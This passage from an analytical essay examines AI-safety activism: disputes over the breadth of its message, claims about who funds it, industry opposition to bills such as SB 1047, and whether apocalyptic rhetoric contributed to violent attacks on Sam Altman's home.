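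Some campaigners accept part of the description. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants the movement to seek out people who are worried about their children or about data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First has a better answer to Ng. He sees jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of one problem, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power. On that view, campaigning about several harms is consistent.

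McCoy's answer connects the harms by blaming people and companies rather than AI itself, so a campaigner who adopts it should make that explicit and leave out harms that the companies didn't cause. The commentator Anton Leicht, who also wants AI regulated, worries that a movement about everybody's concerns will become an "omnicause" and that the laws it wins will leave out extinction. He also fears that a badly run popular movement would damage the field's credibility with experts and weaken the public's vague support for regulation.

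David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, went further than Ng in November 2025, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with a billion dollars from a few wealthy donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

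The Chinese and American publics differ in too many ways, including their governments, news media and recent experience of economic growth, for that gap to identify the cause. Other international surveys partly support Sacks. In *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. But pessimism about jobs was widespread in a newer survey of 37 countries, which Lippert (2026) describes in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. It is hard to believe that a handful of mostly American donors produced that pessimism everywhere.

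Sacks relied on the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She argues that they form a top-down movement, funded mostly by a small circle of effective altruist donors. In her review of 2024 for Techdirt, she put the total at $1.6 billion. About $665 million was a single cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, and roughly $780 million came from Open Philanthropy. The money has paid for technical research as well as advocacy.

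Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and that much of its funding goes to scientific progress. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the risks the donors talk about. The Fox News and Quinnipiac results largely support his claim, but campaigns about existential risk have reached the public too, since most Americans now say they are concerned about human survival.

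### Opponents have organised

Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 also makes the fullest case that there has been a political backlash. She argues that warnings of doom frightened politicians into supporting strict rules which they later regretted. Her examples include the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, said that the regulatory bar had perhaps been set too high. In a report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy, complained about the burden on technology companies.

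The other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. AI-safety groups supported it. Academics, start-ups and defenders of open-source software formed a coalition against it, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024.

The Californian case is good evidence of counter-mobilisation, because people who had not previously worked together organised against a particular bill, SB 1047. The bill was defeated, but a year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European case is weaker evidence, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the wave of extinction warnings, and much of it covers present uses such as software for screening job applicants. Mazzini's regret about the Act's breadth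 is therefore not mainly about having listened to those warnings.

Weiss-Blatt also wrote that the "AI panic" had peaked and then fallen. That may describe the mood among politicians at the end of 2024, but public concern in Pew's surveys barely changed, from 52% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

The opposition has since become well funded. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the AI investors and executives who put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to elect friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation, Birnbaum reports. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by such donors, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state laws limiting AI development. Ng supported it, and one reason he gave was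 that campaigners had moved to the states after failing in Washington.

These opponents might have organised anyway. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and would presumably resist costly rules even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. They also dislike having to follow a different law in each state, whether it concerns catastrophes or children's use of chatbots. The first candidate Leading the Future set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. That suggests opponents respond when campaigning looks likely to become legislation, which would make this kind of backlash hard to avoid for any campaign that might change the law.

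It is less clear whether blaming many harms on AI strengthens the opposition. A broader coalition threatens more companies, including those that build data centres or make chatbots for teenagers, so more of them have a reason to pay for opposition. But it also brings in parents, workers and residents whom legislators may be afraid to offend. The spending figures can't separate these effects.

### Does apocalyptic language encourage violence?

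In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over two years in a public chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

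Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that such language is making a real danger worse. People who believe the end is near will tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams notes that the Islamic State and white supremacists who try to hasten society's collapse have both used visions of the end to justify killing. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had told a podcast that AI would probably cause human extinction. Abrams criticizes company leaders in particular, including Altman and Elon Musk, for their own apocalyptic statements, but doesn't ask anyone to hide the risks.

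Transformer argues the opposite. Climate campaigners have told the public for decades that civilisation is at stake, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Political organising may even prevent attacks by giving frightened and angry people something else to do. The people who cheered the attack online also seemed to be outside the AI-safety movement. Many treated Moreno-Gama as others had treated Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of a health insurer in 2024. They were angry at rich executives, and that anger did not depend on beliefs about superintelligence.

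Both sides could be right, because violence is so rare. If the 27% of voters who think extinction is likely are representative of the roughly 170 million registered voters, some 46 million Americans hold that belief. Almost none of them has attacked anyone, so the belief is clearly not enough to make a person violent. But if apocalyptic language raised each believer's yearly chance of attacking someone from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 25 million, the expected number of attackers would rise from about one a year to about two. No survey could detect that change, and the comparison with climate campaigns is too crude to rule it out.

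Individual cases don't settle the question either. Moreno-Gama's reported writings link his motive to a fear of extinction, but they can't show whether he would have taken up another cause without that fear. Within two days of the petrol bomb, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house, and they reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

Campaigners can state a high probability of catastrophe without suggesting that violence would prevent it. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.
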